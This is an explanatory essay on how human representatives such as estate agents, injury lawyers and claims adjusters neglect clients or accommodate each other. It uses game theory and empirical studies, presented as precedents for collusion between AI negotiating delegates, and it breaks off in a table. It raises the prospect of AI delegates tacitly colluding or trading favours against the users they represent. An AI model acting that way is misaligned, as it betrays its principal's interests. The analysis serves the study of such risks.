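# Repeat-player lawyers, brokers and courtroom workgroups as precedents for collusion between AI delegates

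## How a representative can fail the client

People rely on representatives to sell their houses, settle their injury claims and defend them in court. A representative has skill, time and contacts that the client lacks, so the client can seldom tell whether the representative's advice is good. Economists and legal scholars have long studied what happens when representatives put their own interests, or those of the other side's representative, ahead of the client's. The same questions now arise for AI systems that bargain on a user's behalf.

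A woman selling her home might have one offer, of $400,000, which her estate agent advises her to take. The agent has sold dozens of houses on the same streets, while she has sold one in her life. If the agent keeps 3 percent of the price, another $10,000 would bring the seller $9,700 and the agent $300, but getting it might take several more weekends of viewings.

*He Wasn't On His Client's Side* (Cunningham, 2002) describes Todd Wilson, a construction worker in the San Francisco Bay Area who shattered an ankle falling from a second-storey balcony and lost the leg below the knee after an infection. He hired James Rogers, who advertised as the "People's Lawyer", and the case settled for $85,000, according to a later column in the East Bay Express. Wilson then sued Rogers for malpractice. In July 2002, after an eight-day trial, a judge found that Rogers had forced the settlement on Wilson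 and that Wilson would have won more at trial, and ordered Rogers to pay about $300,000. Rogers's lawyer blamed the ruling on a clerical mix-up and denied that Wilson had lost anything. The ruling never became final. *Sunlight and Settlement Mills* (Engstrom, 2011) lists it as withdrawn that October, and Rogers settled with Wilson out of court.

Suppose a man in a county jail faces a burglary charge. His court-appointed lawyer recommends that he accept the prosecutor's offer of eighteen months in exchange for a guilty plea. A conviction at trial might mean five years. The lawyer has dealt with this prosecutor on scores of similar cases and has a fair idea whether a better offer would come, but the defendant has to take the lawyer's word for it. The lawyer also has forty other cases and will be bargaining with the same prosecutor next week.

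### Principals and delegates

The seller, Wilson and the defendant are principals. A principal is a person or organisation that has a delegate, such as a broker, a lawyer or a piece of software, act for them. Economists usually call the delegate an "agent", but that word also refers to estate agents and AI agents. An insurer that sends a claims adjuster to negotiate with an injured person's lawyer is also a principal. It depends on the adjuster much as the injured person depends on the lawyer, so a settlement can go wrong for either the insurer or the injured person.

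The problem arises when a delegate has information that the principal lacks and their interests may diverge. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems, states these conditions in the standard terms of principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that deals with delegation. Both conditions are needed for the harm to occur. A seller who knew the local market as well as her agent would recognise bad advice and ignore it, and the agent would have no reason to give such advice if he gained and lost exactly as she did.

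Diverging interests can lead a representative to prolong a case as well as rush it. An injury lawyer on a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers, bears the cost of every extra hour and may want to finish early. Engstrom notes that a defence lawyer who bills the insurer by the hour has a reason to prolong the case. A difference of interests can sometimes help the client. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a bargainer can gain by sending a delegate with different incentives. For example, a seller who has to move by Friday may do better with a delegate who is in no hurry.

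Clients can reduce the losses by monitoring their delegates, but not eliminate them. Reputation also helps, especially where someone other than the client can judge the work. Engstrom explains that most American injury lawyers depend heavily on referrals from other lawyers, who can tell good work from bad, so a lawyer who serves clients poorly risks losing business. Firms that find their clients through television advertising largely avoid this check.

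### Neglect, accommodation and side deals

One-sided neglect means that a delegate does less for the principal than it could, without cooperation from the other side's delegate. In the Wilson case, the judge found that Rogers used a "bluff strategy", making cases look ready for trial while secretly cutting the cost of preparing them, and that Rogers failed to retain and prepare an expert witness adequately for Wilson. None of this required help from the other side. An opposing negotiator who sees through such a bluff and offers less is doing their job, not cooperating in the neglect.

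The best-known finding about brokers also concerns one-sided neglect. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more than other homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for observable differences. The comparison concerns how sellers' agents treat sellers. It does not show whether buyers' agents cooperated with them, so it is not by itself evidence of collusion.

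In mutual accommodation, delegates on opposite sides go easy on each other without an explicit agreement, and at least one principal is worse off. The firms Engstrom calls settlement mills show how this might happen. They are American injury practices that advertise heavily, accept most callers, settle in bulk and rarely file a lawsuit. One negotiator may have 200 to 300 open files and deals repeatedly with the same pool of insurance adjusters. Over time the two sides work out going rates for familiar injuries, often based on the client's medical bills. One lawyer at Rogers's firm regarded twice the bills plus lost wages as a good result, and three times the bills as a home run. Adjusters offer something on nearly every claim, even when it is doubtful that anyone was at fault, and the firms seldom press a large claim for as much as a court might award.

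That pattern looks like give and take, but the insurer may be getting loyal service from its adjusters while the client's own lawyers neglect the client. Engstrom attributes the payments on doubtful claims partly to frequent dealings between the same people and partly to the fact that a small claim often costs less to pay than to fight. On this second reading, adjusters offer low sums on large claims because they know that these firms avoid trial. One former negotiator recalled that when she protested at a low offer, adjusters would ask, "What are you going to do about it?", which suggests that they were driving a hard bargain. Engstrom's evidence comes from disciplinary and court records and from interviews with a small, non-random group of former staff, and it does not settle which reading is right.

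A side deal is an explicit exchange between delegates that is hidden from a principal. The burglary defendant's lawyer might promise to talk him into the eighteen months if the prosecutor drops the charges against another of the lawyer's clients. An episode at Rogers's firm comes near to this. A paralegal brought a negotiator a file on which the deadline for suing had passed about two days before. The negotiator knew the insurer's adjuster very well and asked, as a big favour, to date the settlement three days earlier. The adjuster agreed. The claimant gained, and the possible victim was the insurer, which could have refused the claim. Engstrom does not report whether the adjuster got anything in return or whether the insurer knew, so the favour may not have been part of an exchange or hidden from the insurer.

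A client can often fix one-sided neglect by hiring a better representative. But when delegates accommodate each other, the replacement may join the same circle of negotiators and soon learn the same going rates.

### When a quick deal is a good deal

A well-informed client may choose a fast, friendly settlement that looks suspicious to outsiders. Suppose a claimant has a 60 percent chance of winning $100,000 at trial and would spend $15,000 to get there. The trial is worth $45,000 on average, with a 40 percent chance of losing $15,000. An offer of $50,000 today is better, even though it is half of what the claimant would collect by winning.

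Engstrom counts speed as a real advantage of settlement mills. Former staff of one mill, Joe Weiss's San Antonio firm, estimated that its typical cases settled within three to six months. By contrast, industry figures she cites show that 54 percent of car-accident claimants with lawyers waited more than a year for payment, even when the sums were small. A former Weiss lawyer conceded that clients might get a little less, but insisted that getting the money sooner was worth something, as it clearly is for a person with medical bills and little savings.

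Lawsuits are also expensive. When a car-accident victim sues, the insurer's defence costs roughly $9,900 on average, more than three times the value of a $3,000 claim. In a survey of Texas injury lawyers by Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin, 59.2 percent said they would turn down a simple car-accident case with clear fault, adequate insurance and injuries worth $3,000. Without settlement mills, many people with sprains might have no lawyer.

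People with serious injuries fare worse at the same firms than people with minor ones. Some of the firms set quotas for the number or value of claims to close, which rewards negotiators for taking the first offer. One lawyer knew of cases that he thought had settled for $10,000 to $20,000 less because the adjuster expected no trial. Engstrom also cites several studies in which claimants who sued recovered more than those who did not, though she cautions that the lawsuit need not be the cause. Stronger claims may be more likely to reach court. Still, her conclusion that seriously injured clients lose out seems sound, since haste, quotas and the lack of a credible threat of trial would all tend to lower their settlements.

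### The loyal-delegate comparison

To show harm, a study has to compare what the client got with what the client would have got from a loyal and competent delegate. Such a delegate wants what the client wants, has the ordinary skill of the trade, and works with the same facts, opponent and costs as the real one. The comparison covers everything that the client cares about, so a lower price may be no loss if it came with less delay or less risk:

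harm = value to the client of the loyal delegate's result − value to the client of the actual result

Two easier comparisons are misleading, because every compromise looks like a betrayal next to the best result imaginable, and almost any representative looks good next to having none. Marc Franklin and colleagues, whom Engstrom cites, found in 1961 that 90 percent of claimants with a lawyer recovered something, against 65 percent of those who acted for themselves. Those lawyers could have produced that gap even if they recovered far less than they could have for their clients.

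Nobody can directly observe the result a loyal delegate would have obtained, so it is easy to dispute. In the Wilson case, a judge heard eight days of evidence about a single client, yet accounts of the client's loss differ. Engstrom, citing the decision, gives $300,200 as the extra damages a reasonable jury would have awarded. The East Bay Express wrote that the judge thought it a million-dollar case. Rogers's lawyer said there was no loss. Levitt and Syverson used real estate agents selling their own homes as a stand-in for the loyal delegate, since an agent is presumably loyal to himself and as competent as he is when selling for a client.

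### AI delegates

AI delegates are software agents, now usually built on large language models, that negotiate, buy or settle for a user. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe them as autonomous systems that pursue goals for human principals and can search, negotiate and transact in digital marketplaces. The other side often has such an agent too. Retailers are still deciding how much access to give these agents. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks outside agents and builds its own. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini, the retailer's own agent takes over the basket.

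*Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as control of information. A loyal agent does not leak private facts that the other side could exploit, and does not let planted content sway its decisions. An answer can be honest and useful to the other party and still cost the user money. The loyal-delegate comparison uses a broader definition of loyalty, which also includes effort and willingness to hold out for better terms.

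Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to making the comparison directly. The company gave 69 of its employees a $100 budget each and had its Claude models trade their belongings for them. The models interviewed the employees beforehand and bargained with each other without human approval. In the real market, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. On average, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

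The employees did not notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in these mixed markets, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Haiku was disloyal, only that it was a less competent bargainer. But users who cannot see a gap in competence would probably also miss neglect or accommodation. Friendliness did no measurable harm, since employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic had adjusted for their higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so larger stakes or real opponents might change that result.

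*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms and their suppliers, uses theory as the benchmark instead. It assigns a value to each outcome, works out what the theory predicts for that bargain, and checks whether the AI agent creates value, hands value to the other side, or destroys it through delay or by accepting a deal that is worse than none. An agent could hand over value through clumsiness, neglect or accommodation, and comparing the result with the theory is not enough to tell which. Varying the opposing delegate, or whether the two delegates expect to meet again, would help distinguish these explanations.

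## What theory predicts when representatives keep meeting

The simplest model of neglect has one client and one delegate. The delegate receives a share s of whatever the work brings in but bears the whole cost of doing it. If G(e) is the gain from an amount of effort e, and c(e) is what that effort costs the delegate, the delegate does best by working until

s × G′(e) = c′(e)

where G′ and c′ stand for the extra gain and the extra cost of a little more effort. Client and delegate together would do best if the work continued until G′(e) = c′(e). Each further hour usually brings in less than the one before, so a delegate whose share is below one stops too soon.

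Dividing the cost of an hour by the share gives the same rule in dollars. A lawyer whose hour costs $200 and who keeps a third of the recovery will work another hour only if they expect it to add at least $600 to the settlement. An estate agent who values an hour at $50 and keeps 1.5 percent of the sale price would need to expect it to add at least $3,333 to the price.

### The broker's $150 and the lawyer's $5,000

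An estate agent may well keep as little as 1.5 percent of the sale price. Suppose a seller pays a 6 percent commission. Half goes to the buyer's broker, and the seller's agent splits the other half evenly with the agency. If the house sells for $10,000 more, the agent earns another $150 and the seller nets another $9,400. If getting the higher price takes two more weekends of viewings, the agent earns only $75 for each weekend. The seller would probably want the agent to hold those viewings, but the agent has a reason to recommend accepting the current offer.

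Suppose an injury lawyer on a one-third contingency fee could hire another expert and question more witnesses. The work would cost the lawyer $10,000 and raise the settlement by $15,000. The lawyer's fee would rise by only $5,000, so the lawyer would lose $5,000 and would decline to do the work. The client would miss out on $10,000, and the two of them together would be $5,000 worse off than if the lawyer had done it.

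Refusing to do more work is sometimes reasonable. If the same $10,000 of work would add only $8,000 to the settlement, the client would still gain $5,333, but only because someone else paid for the work. A client who had to cover the cost would refuse. A loyal delegate would face the same costs as the real one, so skipping work is neglect only if the work is worth more than it costs.

In principle, clients could solve the problem by sharing costs in the same proportion as gains. If the injured client paid $6,667 of the $10,000, the lawyer would spend $3,333 to earn $5,000 and would go ahead. But few injured people have that much money, and those who do would have to check that the lawyer did the work. Paying by the hour doesn't solve the problem, because a lawyer who charges $300 for an hour that costs $200 to supply gains $100 even if the work doesn't help the client.

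The side with more at stake in future cases can also outspend the other. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) cites Stewart Macaulay's study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to put $40,000 of lawyers' time into a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. A dealer's lawyer on a contingency fee could spend only so much time on the one case.

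The incentives in these examples don't depend on who represents the other side. A contingency-fee lawyer has the same reason to stop early against an old friend as against a stranger. Researchers can therefore try to separate neglect from cooperation between delegates by checking whether a delegate behaves differently with familiar counterparts, but a difference doesn't prove cooperation. A lawyer who knows an adjuster well may need less time to find out what the insurer will pay, so a short negotiation between acquaintances may just be efficient.

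### Two delegates and many cases

Suppose two lawyers face each other in case after case. In each case, a lawyer can either ease off or press hard by demanding documents, preparing for trial and rejecting the usual settlement figure. The payoffs are the lawyers' own, in fees, time saved and standing with their employers. In game theorists' notation, a lawyer gets T = 4 for pressing while the other eases off, R = 3 if both ease off, P = 1 if both press, and S = 0 for easing off while the other presses.

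If the lawyers will never meet again, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by pressing, which gets 4 rather than 3 if the other doesn't press, and 1 rather than 0 if the other does. So both press and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither pressed.

If they expect to meet again, each can ease off for as long as the other does, and press in every later case once the other has pressed. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a lawyer puts on the next case compared with the present one. Easing off every time is worth

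R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

and pressing now, with retaliation ever after, is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Accommodation lasts if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. A lawyer with a δ of one half gets 6 from easing off and 5 from pressing, so eases off. With a δ of one quarter, the lawyer gets 4 from easing off and 4.33 from pressing, so presses.

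Delta (δ) multiplies the chance of another case by how much the lawyer values later payoffs relative to present ones. Two lawyers in a small county might have a 90 percent chance of meeting again next month and value next month's payoffs at 99 percent of today's, which makes δ about 0.89. If the chance is only 20 percent, as it might be in a large city, δ is about 0.2 and the accommodation breaks down.

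Besides a high δ, the lawyers need to recognise each other, remember what happened last time, and have some way to retaliate. A weakness in any of these raises the δ required. If a lawyer takes three cases to notice that the other has been pressing, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.69. If the lawyer retaliates for only one case and then forgives, δ must be at least one half.

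Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know which case will be their last. *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin's study of cooperation between opposing lawyers, sets out the standard argument. In the last case, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so neither cooperates. Both know this in the case before, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier case. Theorists have found exceptions. For example, cooperation can survive in a long series with a known end if the players believe that a few people always cooperate.

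Misunderstandings are another obstacle to cooperation. Gilson and Mnookin point out that an objection to a request for documents may be a hostile move or ordinary advocacy, and the other side may not be able to tell which. Tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won a computer tournament run by Robert Axelrod. When Jonathan Bendor and colleagues ran a similar tournament in which players sometimes misread each other, tit for tat came eighth out of 13, and a more forgiving strategy won. A going rate may help negotiators avoid such confusion. If everyone expects a claim to settle for three times the medical bills, a demand for six times is easy to recognise as hard bargaining.

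Accommodation may never start, even when δ is high enough to sustain it. If both lawyers press in every case, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and repeated dealing gives neither a sure way to move the pair to accommodation. The condition on δ identifies which pairs could sustain accommodation, but a researcher still has to find out whether they do.

### Why both clients cannot lose from the split

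Those payoffs go to the lawyers, and their clients may gain or lose from the same behaviour. When the dispute is over a fixed sum, any money one client loses goes to the other. In Gilson and Mnookin's example, a divorcing couple has $2,000 in a checking account, and another $100 for the wife means $100 less for the husband. Likewise, if loyal lawyers would have settled an injury claim for $60,000 and the actual lawyers settle it for $50,000, the claimant loses $10,000 and the insurer saves that amount.

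For both clients to lose, something has to leave the pot:

claimant's loss + insurer's loss = value wasted + extra fees

Value is wasted when a sale falls through, when a payment arrives a year late, or when the delegates overlook a trade that both clients would have wanted. For example, a plaintiff might prefer a piece of land to cash and value it more than the defendant does. Clients can also lose money to extra fees without anyone making a mistake. If two lawyers who bill by the hour drag out the $60,000 claim and charge $5,000 more each, each client loses $5,000. If the claim then settles for $55,000 instead of $60,000, the claimant loses $10,000 and the insurer breaks even, but the clients' combined loss is still the $10,000 that went to the lawyers.

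Fighting hard over a fixed sum can be wasteful. Richard Block and Jack Stieber, in a study of arbitration over employees' grievances that Gilson and Mnookin discuss, argued that awards were no different when both sides had lawyers than when neither did. If they are right, both sides paid for lawyers only to divide the money as they would have without them. By the same logic, two opposing lawyers who each skip $5,000 of preparation may save each client $5,000 without changing the settlement. Such cooperation harms nobody, so it does not count as mutual accommodation.

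Lawyers who repeatedly face the same opponent can also trade one client's loss for another's gain. In March a lawyer might accept $10,000 too little from an insurance adjuster for one claimant, and in April the same adjuster might add $10,000 for another claimant who is a good source of referrals. The insurer breaks even and the lawyer's fees are unchanged. The average settlement looks normal, so a study that compared only averages would miss the harm to the March client.

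Two perfectly loyal negotiators could produce one pattern that resembles such trading. Studies of car-accident claims have found that insurers overpay small claims and underpay large ones. Like Engstrom, Galanter explains this by the cost of fighting small claims. He adds that adjusters are under pressure to close files, and that people with large claims accept less to avoid delay and risk.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

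A lawyer and an insurer can accept a worse result in one case in return for a better one in another, but a claimant with one injury cannot. Galanter built his essay on this difference. One-shotters, such as accident victims, divorcing spouses and people accused of crimes, go to court only occasionally. Repeat players, such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, handle many similar cases. The two are ends of a scale. In Galanter's ideal type, a repeat player also has little at stake in any single case and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests, so a destitute alcoholic may appear in court constantly and still have few of the advantages.

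Some of those advantages come from experience. The repeat player writes the form contract, keeps the records and has specialists at hand. Other advantages come from having many cases. A claimant with an even chance of winning $100,000 might accept $40,000 rather than risk getting nothing. An insurer with a thousand such cases can expect to pay an average of about $50,000 each, whatever happens in any one of them, so it can hold out for a $40,000 settlement.

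Repeat players can also choose which cases to fight. The US Solicitor General decides which cases the federal government takes to the Supreme Court. According to figures Galanter cites, the Solicitor General approved appeals in about a tenth of the government's appealable defeats, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. A party that can settle its weak cases and appeal its strong ones will tend to get favourable precedents.

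Knowing the officials also helps repeat players. In one court that Herbert Jacob observed, the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two creditors who used the court heavily appeared each day. Over several months the clerk and these creditors got to know each other, and the clerk became more receptive to the creditor's version of a dispute than to the debtor's. Jacob saw no other sign of favouritism, and this bias could have developed without a deal.

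Galanter mentions in a footnote that one-shotters have an advantage of their own. They do not expect to deal with the opponent again, so they can be as harsh as they like without fear of reprisal. In terms of the repeated game, their δ is zero. A one-shotter with money to spend and a reputation for being unreasonable may be a frightening opponent. But the one-shotter's lawyer may be negotiating with the same adjuster next week, so one-shotters who hire a representative can lose the only bargaining advantage their position gives them.

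Lawyers are themselves repeat players, but Galanter doubts that they make up for a client's inexperience. Lawyers who serve one-shotters tend to have lower standing in the profession and more trouble finding clients. He quotes Jerome Carlin and Jan Howard, who observed that small fees and one-time matters encourage lawyers to process poorer clients' cases in bulk. Galanter also notes that scholars disagree about lawyers with divided loyalties. Those who see such lawyers as loyal to the law approve, while critics think they want to stay on good terms with the local court.

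Large organisations have trouble with their delegates too. H. Laurence Ross, whom Galanter cites, found that insurers fought some large claims they would have done better to settle, because settling would have risked an employee's career.

Galanter presented this as conjecture, but court outcomes broadly support it. In a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, Craig Wanner found that businesses and government bodies brought almost six in ten, and that they won more often than individual plaintiffs and settled less. In *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, Donald Farole reviews later work and reports that governments have generally done better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. Organisations also have more money than individuals and can pick stronger claims, so these results do not isolate the effect of repeated dealing. The results also are not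 evidence that lawyers were disloyal, since a repeat player would have most of the advantages Galanter describes even if the one-shotter's lawyer were entirely loyal.

### Lawyers' reputations as a benefit to clients

Gilson and Mnookin argue that a client can gain from having a lawyer who will meet the other side again. In their example, Able and Baker are disputing $100, and each has information that would help the other. Each hands over a sealed envelope containing either all of that information or a version that hides the unfavourable parts. Anyone whose opponent hides information has to spend $15 to extract some of it, and then a judge divides the money. The table shows what each takes home, with Able's amount first.

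| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Able discloses | $50, $50 | $15, $70 |
| Able hides | $70, $15 | $35, $35 |

If Able discloses and Baker hides, the judge sees all of Able's weaknesses but only some of Baker's, and awards Able $30, which leaves $15 after the $15 Able has already spent. Hiding is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both hide and together keep $70 of the $100. Cooperating would save the $30 in costs, so the total they share is not fixed.

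If Able and Baker faced each other regularly, they could sustain disclosure with a δ of at least (70 − 50)/(70 − 35), or about 0.57. Most litigants, however, never meet again. They could sign a contract to cooperate, but a judge would struggle to enforce it, because one side may know that the other is hiding documents and still be unable to prove it.

Lawyers can solve this problem if some of them are known for cooperating. Gilson and Mnookin assume that both clients reveal their choice of lawyer at the start and can switch at no cost until the case gets under way, but not afterwards. If Able and Baker both hire cooperative lawyers, each gets $50. If Baker hires a fighter (a "gladiator" in the paper) instead, Able switches to one too and is no worse off than before. Real lawsuits come fairly close to these assumptions, because the lawyer's name appears on the complaint and replacing a lawyer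 becomes expensive once the lawyer has learned the case.

The lawyer must also have enough to lose. Baker would gain $20 by getting a cooperative lawyer to hide information while Able's lawyer disclosed it, so Baker would pay up to $20 for the betrayal. The lawyer will refuse if a ruined reputation would cost more than that. Each client stands to gain $15 from cooperation, so clients should be willing to pay extra for cooperative lawyers, and these higher fees make the reputation valuable.

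Reputations matter less when lawyers no longer expect to meet. Gilson and Mnookin note that only 38 American law firms had more than 50 lawyers in the late 1950s, compared with 508 in 1985. They suggest that this growth helps explain why commercial litigation became more hostile, because lawyers had fewer chances to learn how a given opponent behaved. The growth should also have made it harder for lawyers to keep accommodating each other at their clients' expense, since this kind of cooperation needs the same conditions. Retirement could have a similar effect, but Gilson and Mnookin doubt that it matters much, because people who have cooperated all their lives come to see themselves as cooperative.

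In some disputes, there is nothing to gain from cooperation. In the 1970s, losing defendants in New York paid at most 6 percent interest for the period before judgment, while market rates ranged from 10.5 percent at the end of 1974 to 21.5 percent at the end of 1980. A defendant who owed $1 million and could earn 12 percent on it would have gained $60,000 from each year of delay, and so would have wanted a combative lawyer.

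The argument also has a weak point, which Gilson and Mnookin discuss under the heading "A Conspiracy of Agents". Clients rely on their own lawyer to notice when the other side's lawyer misbehaves. If the two lawyers agree, even tacitly, to prolong the case and run up fees, the lawyer who should report the misconduct is taking part in it. Thomas Schelling pointed out to Gilson and Mnookin that a cooperative lawyer is also tempted to keep quiet when the opponent has hired a gladiator, because a client who learns of it will switch to a gladiator too.

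Large firms reduce the danger somewhat, because a firm has its own reputation to protect and can supervise its lawyers. Their corporate clients often employ in-house lawyers who can judge the work. But many firms reward lawyers for the hours they bill, which restores the incentive to prolong a case. Associates close to a partnership decision may strongly want more hours and also have the authority to create them.

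The lawyers in this conspiracy bill by the hour and fight too much, whereas settlement mills take a share of the recovery and their lawyers fight too little. Repeated dealing can help a pair of lawyers sustain either pattern, so knowing only that two lawyers meet often is not enough to predict whether their cases will be unusually long or short. Croson and Mnookin later tested the benign side of the theory in a laboratory experiment, *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997), and other researchers have studied real lawyers who already knew each other.

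### Side contracts inside organisations

Lawyers may accommodate each other without ever discussing it, but the economist Jean Tirole studied explicit bargains. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), he modelled an owner who hires a supervisor to find out about a worker. The supervisor may discover something that would cost the worker money, and can report or conceal it. The worker can offer to pay the supervisor to conceal it, an arrangement economists call a side contract.

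Suppose the worker would lose a $1,000 bonus if the owner learned that the job was easy. A supervisor on a fixed salary gains nothing by reporting this, so even a small bribe is enough to prevent a report. If the owner offers a $400 reward for such reports, any bribe between $400 and $1,000 still leaves both the worker and the supervisor better off. The owner has to offer about $1,000 to make concealment unprofitable.

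The owner can offer a smaller reward if a bribe is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. Delegates who are afraid to hand over cash may do favours instead, and a favour that costs the worker $1,000 might be worth only $600 to the supervisor. A reward of a little over $600 would then be enough. Rules that make side payments awkward, such as rotating supervisors or banning gifts, can save the owner money even if they don't stop every bribe.

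Tirole's main conclusion is that such coalitions can greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the flow of information within an organisation. An owner who cannot trust a supervisor's reports gets less from employing one.

The backdated settlement at James Rogers's firm resembles this model, with the insurer as the owner and its adjuster as the supervisor. The claimant's side stood to gain the full value of the settlement if the adjuster stayed silent, and an adjuster on a fixed salary would have had little financial reason to speak up.

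Tirole assumed that the parties would honour a side contract, but no court will enforce one. Delegates who can exchange favours on the spot don't need to meet again. If one of them has to wait for repayment, the bargain depends on the same conditions as tacit accommodation, including a high enough δ. For example, a delegate who expects to change jobs next month has less reason to repay a favour.

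### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

Most of these mechanisms could explain the same disappointing settlement, but they differ in who loses and in what other evidence a researcher should find.

| Mechanism | Who loses | Prediction that the others do not share |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided neglect | The neglectful delegate's own client | Effort rises with the delegate's share of the gain and is the same against strangers and acquaintances |
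| Mutual accommodation | At least one client, but never both through the division alone | With the same fee, a delegate presses less hard against someone they expect to meet again, and harder once the last meeting is in sight |
| Joint prolonging of a case | Both clients | Among lawyers who bill by the hour, familiar pairs take longer and charge more than unfamiliar pairs |
| Trading between clients | One client, to another's benefit | Low settlements for some clients match high ones for others with the same counterpart, and the average looks normal |
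| Repeat-player advantage (Galanter) | The one-shotter | The experienced party does better even when both lawyers are loyal and have never met |
| Reputation for cooperation (Gilson and Mnookin) | Nobody | Both clients do better with cooperative lawyers, but only in disputes where cooperation saves money or creates value |
| Side contract (Tirole) | The principal who does not learn the hidden fact | Concealment becomes more common as the fact becomes more valuable, and less common when the principal pays for disclosure |

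## Brokers' own homes compared with their clients' homes

If estate agents neglect clients because they keep so little of any increase in the price, they should hold out longer for a better offer when they sell their own homes, and sell for more. Researchers can check this with American data because local brokers run shared databases of homes for sale, called multiple listing services, and agents who list their own property must by law disclose that the owner holds a licence.

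### The Chicago-area sales

Levitt and Syverson studied about 98,000 home sales in the Chicago area between 1992 and 2002. Agents owned about 3,300 of the homes, or around 3.4 percent. The two economists compared homes that sold in the same town at about the same time, and adjusted for the features in the database. They also searched the written descriptions for 61 terms, including "amazing", "fantastic" and "tasteful", to capture differences in quality that the standard fields miss. They left out houses that sold more than twice within three years, which excludes many homes that investors buy to resell.

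Their 3.7 percent estimate is for the agent-owned premium, the extra price that agents get for their own homes over clients' comparable homes. On a $300,000 house, the premium is $11,100, or nearly $1,200 for each of the 9.5 extra days that agents' homes took to sell, and most sellers would gladly wait that long for it.

The longer wait is important evidence because owning nicer houses would explain why agents get higher prices, but there is no obvious reason nicer houses would sell more slowly. We would expect both a higher price and a longer wait if agents turn down early offers on their own homes.

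Levitt and Syverson also looked for signs that agents profit from what their clients don't know. An owner on a street of near-identical houses can judge an offer by what the neighbours got, but an owner on a street where every house is different has to rely more on the agent's opinion. If agents take advantage of this, the premium on their own homes should be larger on blocks where the houses vary more, and it was. However, agents' homes on varied blocks could also be better than their neighbours' in more ways that the database doesn't record, which would raise the measured premium even if the agents served their clients faithfully.

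*Conflicts between principals and agents* (Rutherford, Springer and Yavaş, 2005) uses data on sales in Texas between 1998 and 2002. Here too, agents got more for their own houses, but the houses did not take longer to sell. If that is right, agents do not get the higher price by waiting longer. They might work harder or bargain better on their own behalf, or they might own better houses.

### The kitchen that the database leaves out

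Suppose a database records floor area and bedrooms but not whether the kitchen is new. Two houses can then look identical in the data although one has a kitchen from 1975 and the other has granite counters and sells for 10 percent more. This would not matter if agents and clients were equally likely to have new kitchens. But if agents are more likely to have them, a researcher will mistake part of the value of the kitchens for a reward to selling one's own home. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. In this example,

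measured premium = true premium + value of a new kitchen × (share of agents' homes with one − share of clients' homes with one)

Suppose a new kitchen adds 10 percent to a home's price, and 40 percent of agents' homes have one, compared with 15 percent of clients' homes. A comparison that doesn't account for kitchens would then overstate the premium on agents' homes by 10 percent × 0.25, or 2.5 percent of the price. A true premium of 1 percent would appear as 3.5 percent.

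Levitt and Syverson warned in their Chicago study that agents might live in houses that are attractive in ways that are hard to measure, and Rutherford and colleagues warned in their Texas study that agents might buy better houses in the first place.

Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, tried to measure the missing quality using the descriptions that agents write for their listings. In one example, two Phoenix houses sold within two weeks of each other in October 2002, one for $124,000 and the other for $88,000. Both were in the same small census area and had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and just under 1,500 square feet. The first was described as having a custom kitchen and a beautiful pool and spa. The second needed cosmetic repairs and cleaning, and its pool needed replastering. The first house sold for about 15 percent more than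 a statistical model without the text predicted, and the second for about 16 percent less. Adding the text to the model reduced the errors to about 1 percent and 4 percent.

Liu and colleagues selected the words statistically rather than by hand. They took the 2,000 most common words in each city's listings and used the lasso, a procedure that discards weak predictors, to find the words that best predicted the price. They ran it again to find the words that best predicted whether an agent owned the home, and kept the words from both lists, about 600 in each city.

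The second list was necessary because agents tend to make small improvements before selling their own homes. Phrases such as "new paint" and "new carpet" appear unusually often in agents' own listings but are not strong predictors of price. Selecting phrases only by how well they predict price would leave these out, and the value of the improvements would then be counted as part of the premium.

### What remains of the premium

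The table shows the premium that Liu and colleagues estimated with no text, with Levitt and Syverson's word list, and with their own longer list. The last two rows cover only houses that sold at least twice, which lets them compare each house with itself. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 percent significance level.

| Sales | No text | Levitt and Syverson's words | Liu and colleagues' words |
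|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2007–2016 | 3.3%* | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Phoenix, 2000–2013 | 4.1%* | 3.2%* | 1.7%* |
| Atlanta, repeat sales | 6.2%* | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Phoenix, repeat sales | 2.9%* | 1.8%* | 1.3%* |

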